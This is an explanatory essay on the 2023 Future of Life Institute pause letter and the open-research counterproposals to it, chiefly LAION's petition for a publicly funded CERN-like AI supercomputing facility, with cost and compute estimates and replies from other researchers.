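# Open-research counterproposals to the 2023 AI pause letter

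## The pause letter and the terms of the dispute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some researchers shared the institute's unease about a handful of companies building systems that nobody else could examine, but argued that governments should instead fund more AI research and make its results public. The best-known counterproposal of this kind came from LAION (the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. On 29 March 2023 it petitioned for a publicly funded facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

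The two camps disagreed about safety and about who should control the means of doing AI research. Part of the dispute arose because they used "pause" and "open" loosely.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. When news outlets reported the letter on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565.

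The letter called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

The institute proposed that labs and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit compliance. Research would shift to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, mark synthetic content, assign liability for harm and publicly fund technical safety research. LAION wanted similar public funding for safety research.

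The letter limited its demand with the sentence "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute wanted labs to step back from a race towards ever-larger models whose abilities nobody could predict. It repeated the limit on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which described the targets as "a very small pool of actors" and exempted both other research and products already on the market. Read this way, the letter left nearly every university group and non-profit free to carry on, since hardly any of them could have trained a system beyond GPT-4. LAION, however, responded to the letter as a proposal for "decelerating AI research", without that limit.

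No general pause followed. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was talking about "slowing down" AI and placing his hopes in a British-led summit, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

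The 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply because power has no unit. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause would cover runs above some amount. But OpenAI had not published the amount used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known where the threshold was.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

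OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) annoyed researchers by leaving out information, and the results it did include alarmed people. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of human test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, the score rose from 70.0 to 86.4 per cent. The pause letter's footnotes cite the report as evidence that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

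In the same document, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It also said that it was committed to independent auditing and would show further details to additional third parties. OpenAI would have chosen these parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

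One passage shows the effect of the omission. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did this by fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the computation spent on training, and c is the part of the error that no amount of computation removes. The result is useful to readers interested in safety because it bears on whether developers can foresee what a larger model will do. But the published graph measures computation only relative to GPT-4, which is set at 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computation any of the models used.

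So people guessed at GPT-4's size and training data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, used the published curve to estimate roughly 17 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 28 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. Christoph Schuhmann, one of LAION's founders, supposed about 15 trillion tokens, ten times the 1.5 trillion used to train Meta's LLaMA. His colleague Jenia Jitsev thought one feature of GPT-4's architecture was fairly certain and the rest was speculation. More than a year later, the transparency index in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, dated May 2024, still listed GPT-4's data size as "Not disclosed".

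Both camps objected to the secrecy. The pause letter criticized "unpredictable black-box models" and called on labs to stop making bigger ones. LAION saw the secrecy itself as the hazard. In Helmholtz's interview *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, published two days before the petition, Jitsev had said of company research in general that outsiders could not check how a model was made or which data went into it, and that this created safety problems of its own. OpenAI had given safety as a reason for withholding the details. Much of the later argument over open research is about whether secrecy makes models safer or more dangerous, and for which models.

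### Degrees of access

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. During training, the developer uses text, images or other data to set the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A company can keep both the weights and the training data to itself and still sell the use of the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the company's computers and get answers back.

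A month before the pause letter, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of release for AI systems, from fully closed through staged, hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale with finer divisions at the open end. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the developer withholds other components; Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and either its training data or a way to rebuild that data. The strictest definition also requires a licence with no restrictions on use.

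People often call all of these "open source", a term from ordinary software, where the source code is more or less the whole product. The OECD considers the term imprecise for AI because a model consists of code, documentation, data and weights, and a developer can publish some without the others. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* goes further, stating that weights alone do not give people what they need to study and modify a system.

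OpenAI's CLIP, for example, is a model trained on 400 million captioned images that scores how well any caption fits any picture. Suppose a researcher suspects that it matches the word "doctor" more readily to photographs of men than of women, and wants to know why.

If OpenAI had offered CLIP only through an API, she could submit thousands of photographs and tabulate the scores. That might show that the bias exists, but not what causes it. She also couldn't be sure of repeating the measurement, since a provider can change the model behind an API without telling anyone.

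In fact OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so she can keep a fixed copy on her own machine, inspect its internal computations and retrain it lightly to see whether the bias goes away. She needs nobody's permission for this, but neither does someone who wants to strip the safeguards out of a more dangerous model whose weights are public, and the developer cannot take those weights back. She still cannot look at the captions CLIP learned from, because OpenAI kept the dataset private.

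For that she can use OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart whose models LAION and its partners trained on public data. She can search the training set for pictures captioned "doctor", count the men and women, rebalance the pairs, retrain the model and compare the results. Only retraining on the rebalanced data tests her explanation directly, but it is also the expensive step.

Most of the expense comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Mehdi Cherti, who works with Jitsev, told Helmholtz that even comparatively small training runs in this field quickly take 300,000 GPU hours. A run that size would take one chip 34 years. JUWELS, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, has about 4,000 suitable chips, and the run would take about three days if the work were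 divided perfectly among all of them.

University researchers can seldom buy such a machine, but they can apply for time on one. This is called public compute, meaning computing capacity that governments pay for and open to researchers or firms on stated terms. *Open-source AI*, Hahn's April 2023 report for the German technology site heise, describes Jitsev and his collaborators applying for time on JUWELS and on Summit, a machine at the Oak Ridge laboratory in the United States. Jitsev said even these machines were too small compared with what the large companies had.

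### LAION and its dataset

LAION began in 2021 in an online chat group for AI enthusiasts on Discord. OpenAI had announced DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, that January. Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Germany, feared that companies would keep the data needed to build such models to themselves. In a Bloomberg feature carried by Gulf News, he recalled thinking that control by "one, two or three companies" would be bad for society. He and others from the group started collecting captioned images as volunteers. The machine-learning company Hugging Face made a one-off donation, and Mostaque, then planning the business that became Stability AI, gave them cloud computing worth about $9,000 or $10,000.

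The group was less amateur than this suggests. Jitsev, its scientific lead, had been at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre since 2017, according to Helmholtz, and he and Cherti helped LAION's volunteers get access to its machines. This let a network with almost no money of its own train and test models on one of Europe's largest public computers. LAION's case for public compute drew on its experience of such a machine's uses and limits.

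Its best-known product is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They picked out images with "alt-text", the short description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They downloaded the images, discarded tiny files and very short texts, and used CLIP to measure how well each description matched its image. CLIP converts an image and a text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, u and v. The team computed their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They removed English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. The filtering left just under 6 billion of some 50 billion candidates.

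The release consists of image links and captions, scores for likely pornographic content and watermarks, and a public search tool. Users have to download the images themselves. The team labelled most of the offensive material instead of deleting it, so that others could study it, and strongly advised using the data only for academic research. Stability AI had by then trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the collection. After outsiders found links to illegal images in the original, LAION issued a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion link-caption pairs.

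CLIP models trained on 400 million of LAION's open image-text pairs matched or came close to OpenAI's originals, which were trained on private data, across a range of tests. The work won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. It is good evidence that outsiders can reproduce a closed result of that size, but weaker evidence that they could reproduce GPT-4, a far more expensive model of a different kind. The result also depended partly on OpenAI, because LAION filtered its data using OpenAI's published CLIP weights.

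### Three kinds of reply

Opponents of the pause letter held different positions, and some simply rejected the idea of a pause. Bill Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a six-month moratorium would stop only those who signed, when the whole world, including China, would have to stop. Neither objection depends on a view on open research.

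Other critics, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, thought the letter focused too much on science-fiction scenarios and too little on harms that AI systems were already causing. The letter's first footnote cites a paper Gebru co-wrote. The institute replied in its FAQs that it also took discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power seriously, and saw no need to choose. These critics mostly wanted regulation and accountability for existing products, which would not require building a new model, open or closed.

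The counterproposals asked for more open or public research, either in place of a pause or alongside one. LAION's *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called a slowdown "understandable but untenable" and asked governments for its CERN-like facility instead. LAION agreed with others who rejected the pause that it would not work, and with many critics of present harms that a few companies held too much power, but its remedy was a facility built by the state. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* highlighted this public role at the time. European policy on open-source AI then consisted almost entirely of regulation, with legislators amending the draft AI Act to cover general-purpose systems, and the petition pointed to the need for public capacity as well.

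## What LAION's petition asked for

LAION published its petition on 29 March 2023 on its own blog and on the petition website openPetition. The two texts make the same requests but describe the pause letter and the big companies differently. Christoph Schuhmann, Huu Nguyen, Robert Kaczmarczyk and Jenia Jitsev wrote the petition. Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, lists all but Nguyen among LAION's founding members in its profile *LAION* (2023).

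### A public facility with 100,000 chips

*Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), as posted on openPetition, is addressed to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. On the blog, Schuhmann and colleagues added "other willing countries". They wanted these governments to jointly fund an international supercomputing facility comparable to CERN "in scale and impact". They did not propose a site, a budget or a way to divide the cost.

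The facility was to have at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, either GPUs or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for one kind of task). LAION wrote of "a diverse array of machines", so 100,000 is a minimum for the whole facility, and the chips need not all be in one computer. Chips training a large model together exchange results constantly and need a very fast network between them. A hundred separate machines with 1,000 chips each would therefore be poor for training a single model like GPT-4, though they would serve many small projects well.

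Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run the machines, and "democratically elected institutions" in the participating countries would oversee them. That description fits a committee of national parliaments and, arguably, a council of government delegates like the one that governs CERN, and LAION did not choose between the two.

Jitsev had been making part of this case for two years. He and Mehdi Cherti co-wrote *JUWELS Booster* with Kesselheim, Herten and colleagues (2021), describing the part of Jülich's supercomputer that holds its GPUs. They pointed out that nobody had released the full code or trained models behind GPT-3, DALL-E or AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. They added that groups trying to reproduce such work needed a great deal of computing power, and the petition later gave a figure for how much.

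### Open models, training data and small firms

LAION wanted researchers everywhere to be able to "access and refine advanced AI models, such as GPT-4". OpenAI owned GPT-4 and had not released it, so the petition must have meant new models of similar ability. Hahn read it this way, reporting that LAION wanted open-source replicas as large and powerful as GPT-4 as quickly as possible. One reason for the hurry, according to the same article, was that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expected the best-funded firms' lead to become unassailable from 2025 or 2026.

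LAION wanted the models to be open source and trained on sound, video and program code as well as text. Researchers would also get the training data, so they could work out what a model had learned and how it functioned, which LAION considered impossible through an API. This is close to the definition of a fully open model, but LAION promised the data only to researchers and said nothing about licences or about copyrighted material in the data.

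In the economic part of the petition, LAION argued that small and medium-sized companies could take a large foundation model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples) and keep control of both the weights and the data. For example, a small firm that makes translation software for hospitals could do all the work on its own servers with an open model. If it used GPT-4 instead, it would have to send patients' records to an outside company's computers, and its product might behave differently whenever that company changed the model. LAION expected the same control to appeal to government offices.

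Firms could get this benefit without using the supercomputer, since they need only the finished weights and enough hardware to run them. So the economic case depends on someone publishing good models, which could come from a large public machine or from a company that gives its weights away.

### Laboratories with security levels

LAION also asked for AI safety laboratories at the facility, with "well-defined security levels" like those in biology, where laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms have stricter containment. At the AI laboratories, internationally recognized experts would carry out "high-risk developments" under rules set by democratic institutions, using their own publicly funded computing. They would study developments that a broad scientific consensus expected to do significant harm, and design countermeasures in time.

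The petition does not describe any of the levels. It does not specify whether the strictest laboratory would be cut off from the internet, who would assign a project to a level, or what would happen to the weights of a dangerous model after the study. It does require the results of safety research to be available to other researchers and society at large. A "result" could be a description of a fault, a defence against it, or a model that demonstrates it, and publishing the model is far riskier than publishing the other two.

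The consensus condition is also hard to meet. In spring 2023, prominent researchers publicly disagreed about which dangers of AI were real. If the laboratories had needed to wait for broad agreement before studying a danger, they might have had little to study or started late.

### The two wordings

| Passage | openPetition | Schuhmann and colleagues, on LAION's blog |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI research down | "misguided" | "understandable but untenable" |
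| Effect on safety and progress | "might be detrimental" | "will be detrimental" |
| Secret work by companies and states | a slowdown "could create a breeding ground" for it | they "will make advancements in the dark" |
| What a slowdown would hold back | "AI development" | "public AI development" |
| Companies with too much power | Microsoft, OpenAI and Google | "large corporations", without names |

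LAION wrote more politely about the pause letter on its blog than on openPetition, but with more certainty about what a pause would do. On openPetition it warned that a slowdown might backfire, which is hard to dispute, while on the blog it predicted that a slowdown would backfire. A single pause that companies visibly kept would be strong evidence against that prediction.

The blog's phrase "public AI development" also fits the letter badly, since the letter left nearly all public research alone.

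The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* quoted the sharper version of the petition, the openPetition text, including the names of the three companies and the "breeding ground" passage.

### What Schuhmann added in April

Neither text states a cost. A month later, in an interview with the technology news site Sifted (Smith, 2023, *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*), Schuhmann estimated that governments would need to invest $1 billion to $5 billion, and said they would have to act quickly for it to be worthwhile. For comparison, Smith noted that the American defence budget was over $800 billion and that Bavaria alone had announced a €300 million fund for quantum technology.

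Schuhmann also suggested that politicians and scientists elect a board of directors for the facility "without years of bureaucracy". Its members would represent AI professors, open-source researchers and medium-sized businesses. The board would decide quickly which applicants could use the machine, provided they passed "basic security checks".

Schuhmann's proposal is more specific than the petition and somewhat looser. Voters would influence the board only through the politicians who helped to elect it. The three groups on the board are also the most likely to want time on the machine, and Schuhmann mentioned no seat for safety specialists. Basic checks on users could coexist with strict laboratories for the most dangerous projects if somebody noticed in time that an ordinary project had become dangerous, but he did not explain in the interview who would do that.

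Schuhmann called legislating for a slowdown "a lost battle". He expected companies such as OpenAI to continue their research whatever politicians decided, even if they could not release the results as a new model. He worried less about an AI escaping human control than about disruption at work and about inequality if a few big companies owned the technology. He did think AI systems able to operate humanoid robots could arrive within a decade.

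Smith asked whether building a huge public AI machine was like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann replied that weapons are designed to cause damage, whereas an AI model is "more like a magic wand". He said some people would use it for harm, but he expected most to use it for good, including for public security. He compared this with the alarm over computer viruses in the 1990s, saying that viruses had not overwhelmed the internet because most users wanted it to be safe.

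The comparison works for harms that many well-meaning people can limit or repair. Computer viruses mostly fit, since people can install a patch and restore their files. It works less well if one person can do harm that the majority cannot undo, because then the number of good users hardly matters. The dispute is therefore partly about how attack and defence compare in each field. Optimism or pessimism about human nature, which Schuhmann thought decisive, does not settle that.

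Schuhmann also gave the example of an AI that could cure cancer within five years but whose release carried a 0.001 per cent chance of disaster. He said he could not decide alone how to weigh the two and that the decision needed a democratic process. But most of the disagreement is about the probability of disaster. One objector on openPetition's page asserted that half of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. That is 10,000 times Schuhmann's figure, and people whose estimates differ this much will disagree about release even if they value cures and disasters identically.

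### What 100,000 chips could do

A worked example shows how large the request was. The time T that a training run takes is

T = C / (N × P × u)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, N is the number of chips, P is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, and u is the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice.

OpenAI has not published C for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations from the likely hardware and training time, and labels the estimate low-precision. A reasonable assumption for u is 40 per cent, because Meta got about that from some 16,000 H100 chips when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

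According to Kesselheim and colleagues, JUWELS Booster has 3,744 NVIDIA A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The best widely sold chip at the time of the petition was the A100's successor, the H100. NVIDIA lists its peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the chip can reach that speed only when it can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Ordinary training does not allow this, so the usable peak is about 990 trillion.

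| | JUWELS Booster | 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip, operations per second | 312 trillion | 989.5 trillion |
| Whole machine at 40 per cent utilisation | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time for a GPT-4-sized run | about 520 days | about 6 days |

The run would take about 17 months at Jülich, and no other scientist could use the GPUs during that time. The proposed facility would finish in about a week. It would be roughly 85 times faster because it would have 27 times as many chips, each more than three times as fast. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is off by a factor of two, both times change by that factor and the ratio stays the same.

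The assumption about utilisation is weaker for the larger machine, since 100,000 chips are harder to keep busy than 4,000. At 20 per cent utilisation, the run would take 12 days. Lee (2025) provides a rough check in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculating that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. Epoch AI rates that site at about 370,000 H100s, so 100,000 would take roughly five days per run. Lee also works at Epoch AI and uses its figures for GPT-4, so the agreement supports the arithmetic about chips but is little evidence of GPT-4's true size.

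*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring the total computation for a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. On that basis, a GPT-4 project would occupy the whole facility for one to three and a half weeks.

So LAION asked for much more computing power than training GPT-4 needed. In three months, about as long as OpenAI took to train GPT-4, the facility could have completed a run some 15 times as large. The pause letter would have prohibited such a run during the six months. In practice, a six-month pause would almost certainly have ended before the facility was running. Five governments would first have had to agree on a budget and then buy almost a fifth of a year's supply of H100s. TSMC, which manufactures the chips, was on course to deliver 550,000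 of them in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023).

### Whether $5 billion would have paid for it

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* put the street price of the cheapest H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, and The Decoder reported retail prices of up to $40,000. At those prices, 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion to $4 billion, which is within Schuhmann's range.

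The chips would also need servers and a network. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that NVIDIA sold a complete server with eight H100s for about $270,000, or $33,750 per chip. At that price, 100,000 chips with their servers would cost about $3.4 billion. Cottier and colleagues assume that the network between servers accounts for 19 per cent of the total hardware cost. Adding it brings the total to about $4.2 billion.

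When Cottier and colleagues do not know a server's price, they multiply the price of a single chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then add the cost of the network. With 2023 retail prices, this method gives between $5 billion and $8 billion. The lower figure of $4.2 billion is probably more accurate, because it starts from the price of an actual H100 server, whereas the factor of 1.64 is an average over three older chips. Governments might also have negotiated a discount.

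The top of Schuhmann's range would therefore have roughly covered the hardware, leaving little for land, buildings, cooling, staff and electricity. The chips alone would draw up to 70 megawatts. The bottom of the range, $1 billion, was too low because it would have bought only about 24,000 H100s with their servers and network. In undated slides, LAION kept to the upper figure, about $5 billion for 100,000 GPUs, and suggested that the EU provide the machine to companies and researchers as it provides roads.

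The comparison with roads is apt in one respect, because many groups could share a machine and each bear a small part of its cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run used only about $40 million in hardware value and energy. A university group training one such model would need the whole machine for a few months and then have little use for it. Renting from a commercial cloud also avoids the purchase, although rental prices in the same study were about twice as high on average.

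But roads last longer than AI hardware. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware is worth 10^(−0.14t) of its purchase price after t years, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. By that formula, it keeps 72 per cent of its value after one year and 20 per cent after five. A $4.2 billion machine would lose more than $1.1 billion in its first year. If the hardware was meant to stay "state-of-the-art", Schuhmann's one-off investment would have been the first of several.

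### The request beside the clusters of 2026

No single site is known to have had as much computing power as 100,000 H100s when LAION made its request. According to Epoch AI, the first to reach that level was Colossus 1, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, in September 2024, about 17 months after the request. Since then, the computing power of the largest known site has doubled about every seven months.

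In late November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. This unit expresses the peak speed of different chips as a number of H100s. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, had 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had 818,000. A facility with 100,000 actual H100s would have about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. SpaceXAI's fleet is still growing. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company was nearing 1.44 million GPUs in operation.

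Epoch AI derives most of its figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects its estimates for the record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also points out that companies divide their sites among many jobs, so a site's size is an upper limit on what one training run there can use. Even with generous allowance for both limitations, a facility that would have led the world in 2023 would be modest in 2026. However, LAION asked for state-of-the-art chips, and 100,000 of the chips on sale in 2026 would provide considerably more computing power than 100,000 H100s.

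Public supercomputers have grown more slowly. Jülich's newer one, JUPITER, has had 24,000 GPUs since September 2025, according to *Forschungszentrum Jülich (FZJ)*, a listing by Gauss-Allianz, the association of German supercomputing centres.

### The safety argument in steps

LAION wanted the facility for independence and economic benefit as well as for safety. But only the safety argument answers the pause letter directly, since a country could build a public supercomputer and still agree to a pause. Set out in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

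1. A pause moves AI development out of sight. Companies and states carry on in secret, while public researchers become less able to examine advanced systems.
2. Open access finds faults faster. If academics and volunteers can study a model and its training data, they identify and deal with risks sooner than they could through an API.
3. Secured laboratories contain the dangerous work. Experts there can study the most harmful developments under public rules and prepare countermeasures.
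4. Safety therefore needs no slowdown. In LAION's words, its plan "will cover the safety aspect without dampening progress".

The claim about secrecy is an argument against a pause, but it gives no reason to think that open research is safe. The case for LAION's alternative depends on both openness and containment, with ordinary models released openly and dangerous ones kept in secured laboratories. Someone would have to tell the two apart before release, because a release can't be undone.

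The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption about speed. The same 100,000 chips would help researchers find faults and build more capable models, which may have new faults. If the facility doubled the rate at which people fixed faults but tripled the rate at which new ones appeared, a slowdown might still be safer even if all three premises were true.

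## Other replies that proposed open research instead of a pause

Other researchers and institutes answered the pause letter in the weeks after LAION did. Most of them also doubted that a pause would work, but none asked for anything as specific as LAION's request for 100,000 accelerators. Some called for "transparency" or "public" AI without asking for open models. The clearest counterproposals came from the heads of ETH Zurich's AI centre, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Holger Hoos, who had signed the pause letter.

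### Training models in the open

In *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, ETH News interviewed Andreas Krause, chair of the AI Center at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and Alexander Ilic, the center's executive director. Krause doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze, because companies and states had too much at stake. He also thought it would be hard to define what the freeze covered without distorting competition or holding up useful applications. Developers could keep training models in secret, and work that had been largely open would become inaccessible. Outsiders would then find it almost impossible to learn which data a model had been trained on, or to trace its biases and flaws to that data.

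Krause added that there were already signs of this secrecy. That weakens his argument somewhat, because OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's details before anyone published a call for a pause. If competition was making laboratories more secretive anyway, the case against a pause depends on how much more secrecy a pause would add.

Ilic wanted researchers to train new language models transparently, which he considered the only way to make such systems more trustworthy, safe and reliable. Asked about the letter's safety protocols, he agreed that testing and certification mattered for particular applications, but he did not want researchers to devote themselves entirely to auditing existing models.

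An auditor can measure a finished model's faults, but a team that trains its own model can change the decisions that cause them. As examples, Ilic said researchers could build open datasets for the cultural and linguistic groups that large companies neglect in favour of the biggest markets and languages, and could pay attention to who rates a model's answers. Developers commonly train a model towards whichever of two answers raters prefer, so the raters' assumptions become part of the model. If nearly all the raters come from one country, the model may learn that country's idea of a polite or sensible answer. Ilic said nobody could force commercial providers to deal with this, but research could make it easier for them.

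Krause and Ilic made a counterproposal whose safety argument resembles LAION's claim that open access exposes faults. They did not ask for new public money or a new facility, though they were recommending the kind of work their own centre does. Their plan also conflicted less with the letter than it appears to in the interview, since the letter exempted models below GPT-4's level. ETH Zurich later helped train an open Swiss language model.

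### Public control without open models

TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, responded on 31 March with *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), which supports most of the letter. Its chief executive, Tjark Tjin-A-Tsoi, took the call very seriously and urged the government and TNO's partners to invest quickly in safety research. The article compares AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell without testing their effects and side effects. Stephan Raaijmakers, a language-modelling specialist at TNO, said researchers understood the architecture of large models but not how the amounts of data, parameters and computing power combined to produce the models' abilities.

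TNO objected that a pause seemed to ignore the geopolitical nature of an arms race, at a time when knowledge of the technology had to stay at the forefront. The article does not develop this point, but the reasoning is probably that a country that stops while its rivals continue will soon lack the expertise to judge or regulate their systems. However, the pause proposed in the letter covered every key actor, so the objection holds only if some of them would refuse or cheat.

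TNO, which later worked on a Dutch language model called GPT-NL, asked for public control and public research money but not for open release. If large models were to become a public knowledge infrastructure, TNO wanted them to be "public and accountable" and not the product of an uncontrolled race between technology companies. It suggested democratic control, proper oversight, ways for citizens to invoke their rights, and facilities for testing systems before anyone uses them outside the laboratory. A government could do all this while keeping the model's weights secret. It could run the model on its own computers, offer it through an API, publish the audits and answer to parliament for the results.

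Sasha Luccioni's reply is less of a counterproposal. She was a research scientist at Hugging Face, whose platform distributes open models. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, she said the letter misdirected attention towards hypothetical powers and harms and proposed a vague, ineffective remedy. To deal with existing harms, she said, lawmakers could require more transparency about language models' training data and capabilities, and legislate on where and when people may use the models.

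Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Under the first measure, the hospital could find out what kind of text the model had learned from and how well it performed. The second might forbid this use however well the model performed. Neither measure obliges the developer to publish the weights or a government to pay for research. Disclosure would help outside researchers, but Luccioni was mainly asking for regulation. Urs Gasser, a professor of technology governance, was also mainly asking for regulation. He rejected the freeze in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) and favoured a technical inspection agency for AI.

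In the same Vice article, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said the letter exaggerated what AI could do. He thought the exaggeration would probably lead companies to lock their models down further, which would make real security risks harder to address. In his view, alarm alone could cause the secrecy that Krause feared a pause would bring.

### Free research and regulated products

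Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause in an online discussion on 7 April 2023. LeCun called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism", according to VentureBeat. He supported regulating products that reach people but saw no point in regulating research and development, because doing so would reduce the knowledge needed to make the technology better and safer.

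This distinction is difficult to apply to training a model larger than GPT-4. LeCun said OpenAI was now developing products rather than doing research, since it revealed nothing about how its systems worked. By that reasoning, regulators could have had a say over GPT-4's successor. But he wanted them to act when a company put a product into use, while the letter called for laboratories to stop before training. LeCun expected companies to try a product on a small scale, find any real harm and withdraw it, much as engineers gradually made cars and aircraft safer. Like Schuhmann's comparison with computer viruses, this approach works only for harms that people can still repair, and the harm also has to appear during the trial.

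Ng suggested more safety research, more transparency and auditing, and more public spending on basic AI research, for example through the US National Science Foundation. LeCun agreed that more safety work was better than a blanket pause, and described himself as a strong supporter of open research. But these suggestions took up little of the discussion. The following week, Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023) summarized their case without mentioning public funding or open research. He wrote that the letter's premises were sensationalistic, that a pause was unworkable without government intervention, and that such intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. Both men were mainly defending the freedom to continue AI development.

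LeCun and Ng also disagreed with LAION about whether the state needed to build anything. They expected companies to supply much of what LAION wanted from governments. When an audience member asked whether a few companies would own the most advanced models, LeCun was not worried and Ng was only slightly worried. Both expected competition to provide plenty of models, many small enough to run on modest hardware. Ng praised the release of the LLaMA models by Meta, where LeCun worked.

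One of Ng's arguments against the pause weakens the case for open release. He accepted the containment rules that biologists agreed on for recombinant DNA at the 1975 Asilomar conference, because even a powerful government cannot shut off a pathogen once it has escaped. He thought AI was different because governments can make companies shut down their servers. Shutting down servers stops a model that is available only through an API, but not one whose weights thousands of people have copied. LLaMA's weights had leaked online the month before.

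Ben Goertzel (2023) argued in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* for open, decentralized AI systems under democratic control that would advance faster than those of the large technology companies. They would be designed to run across a network of computers with no central controller, owner or regulator. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, which develops such a platform, so he was recommending his own project. He did not ask governments to fund it, and he thought big companies take over most innovations, including those that governments fund.

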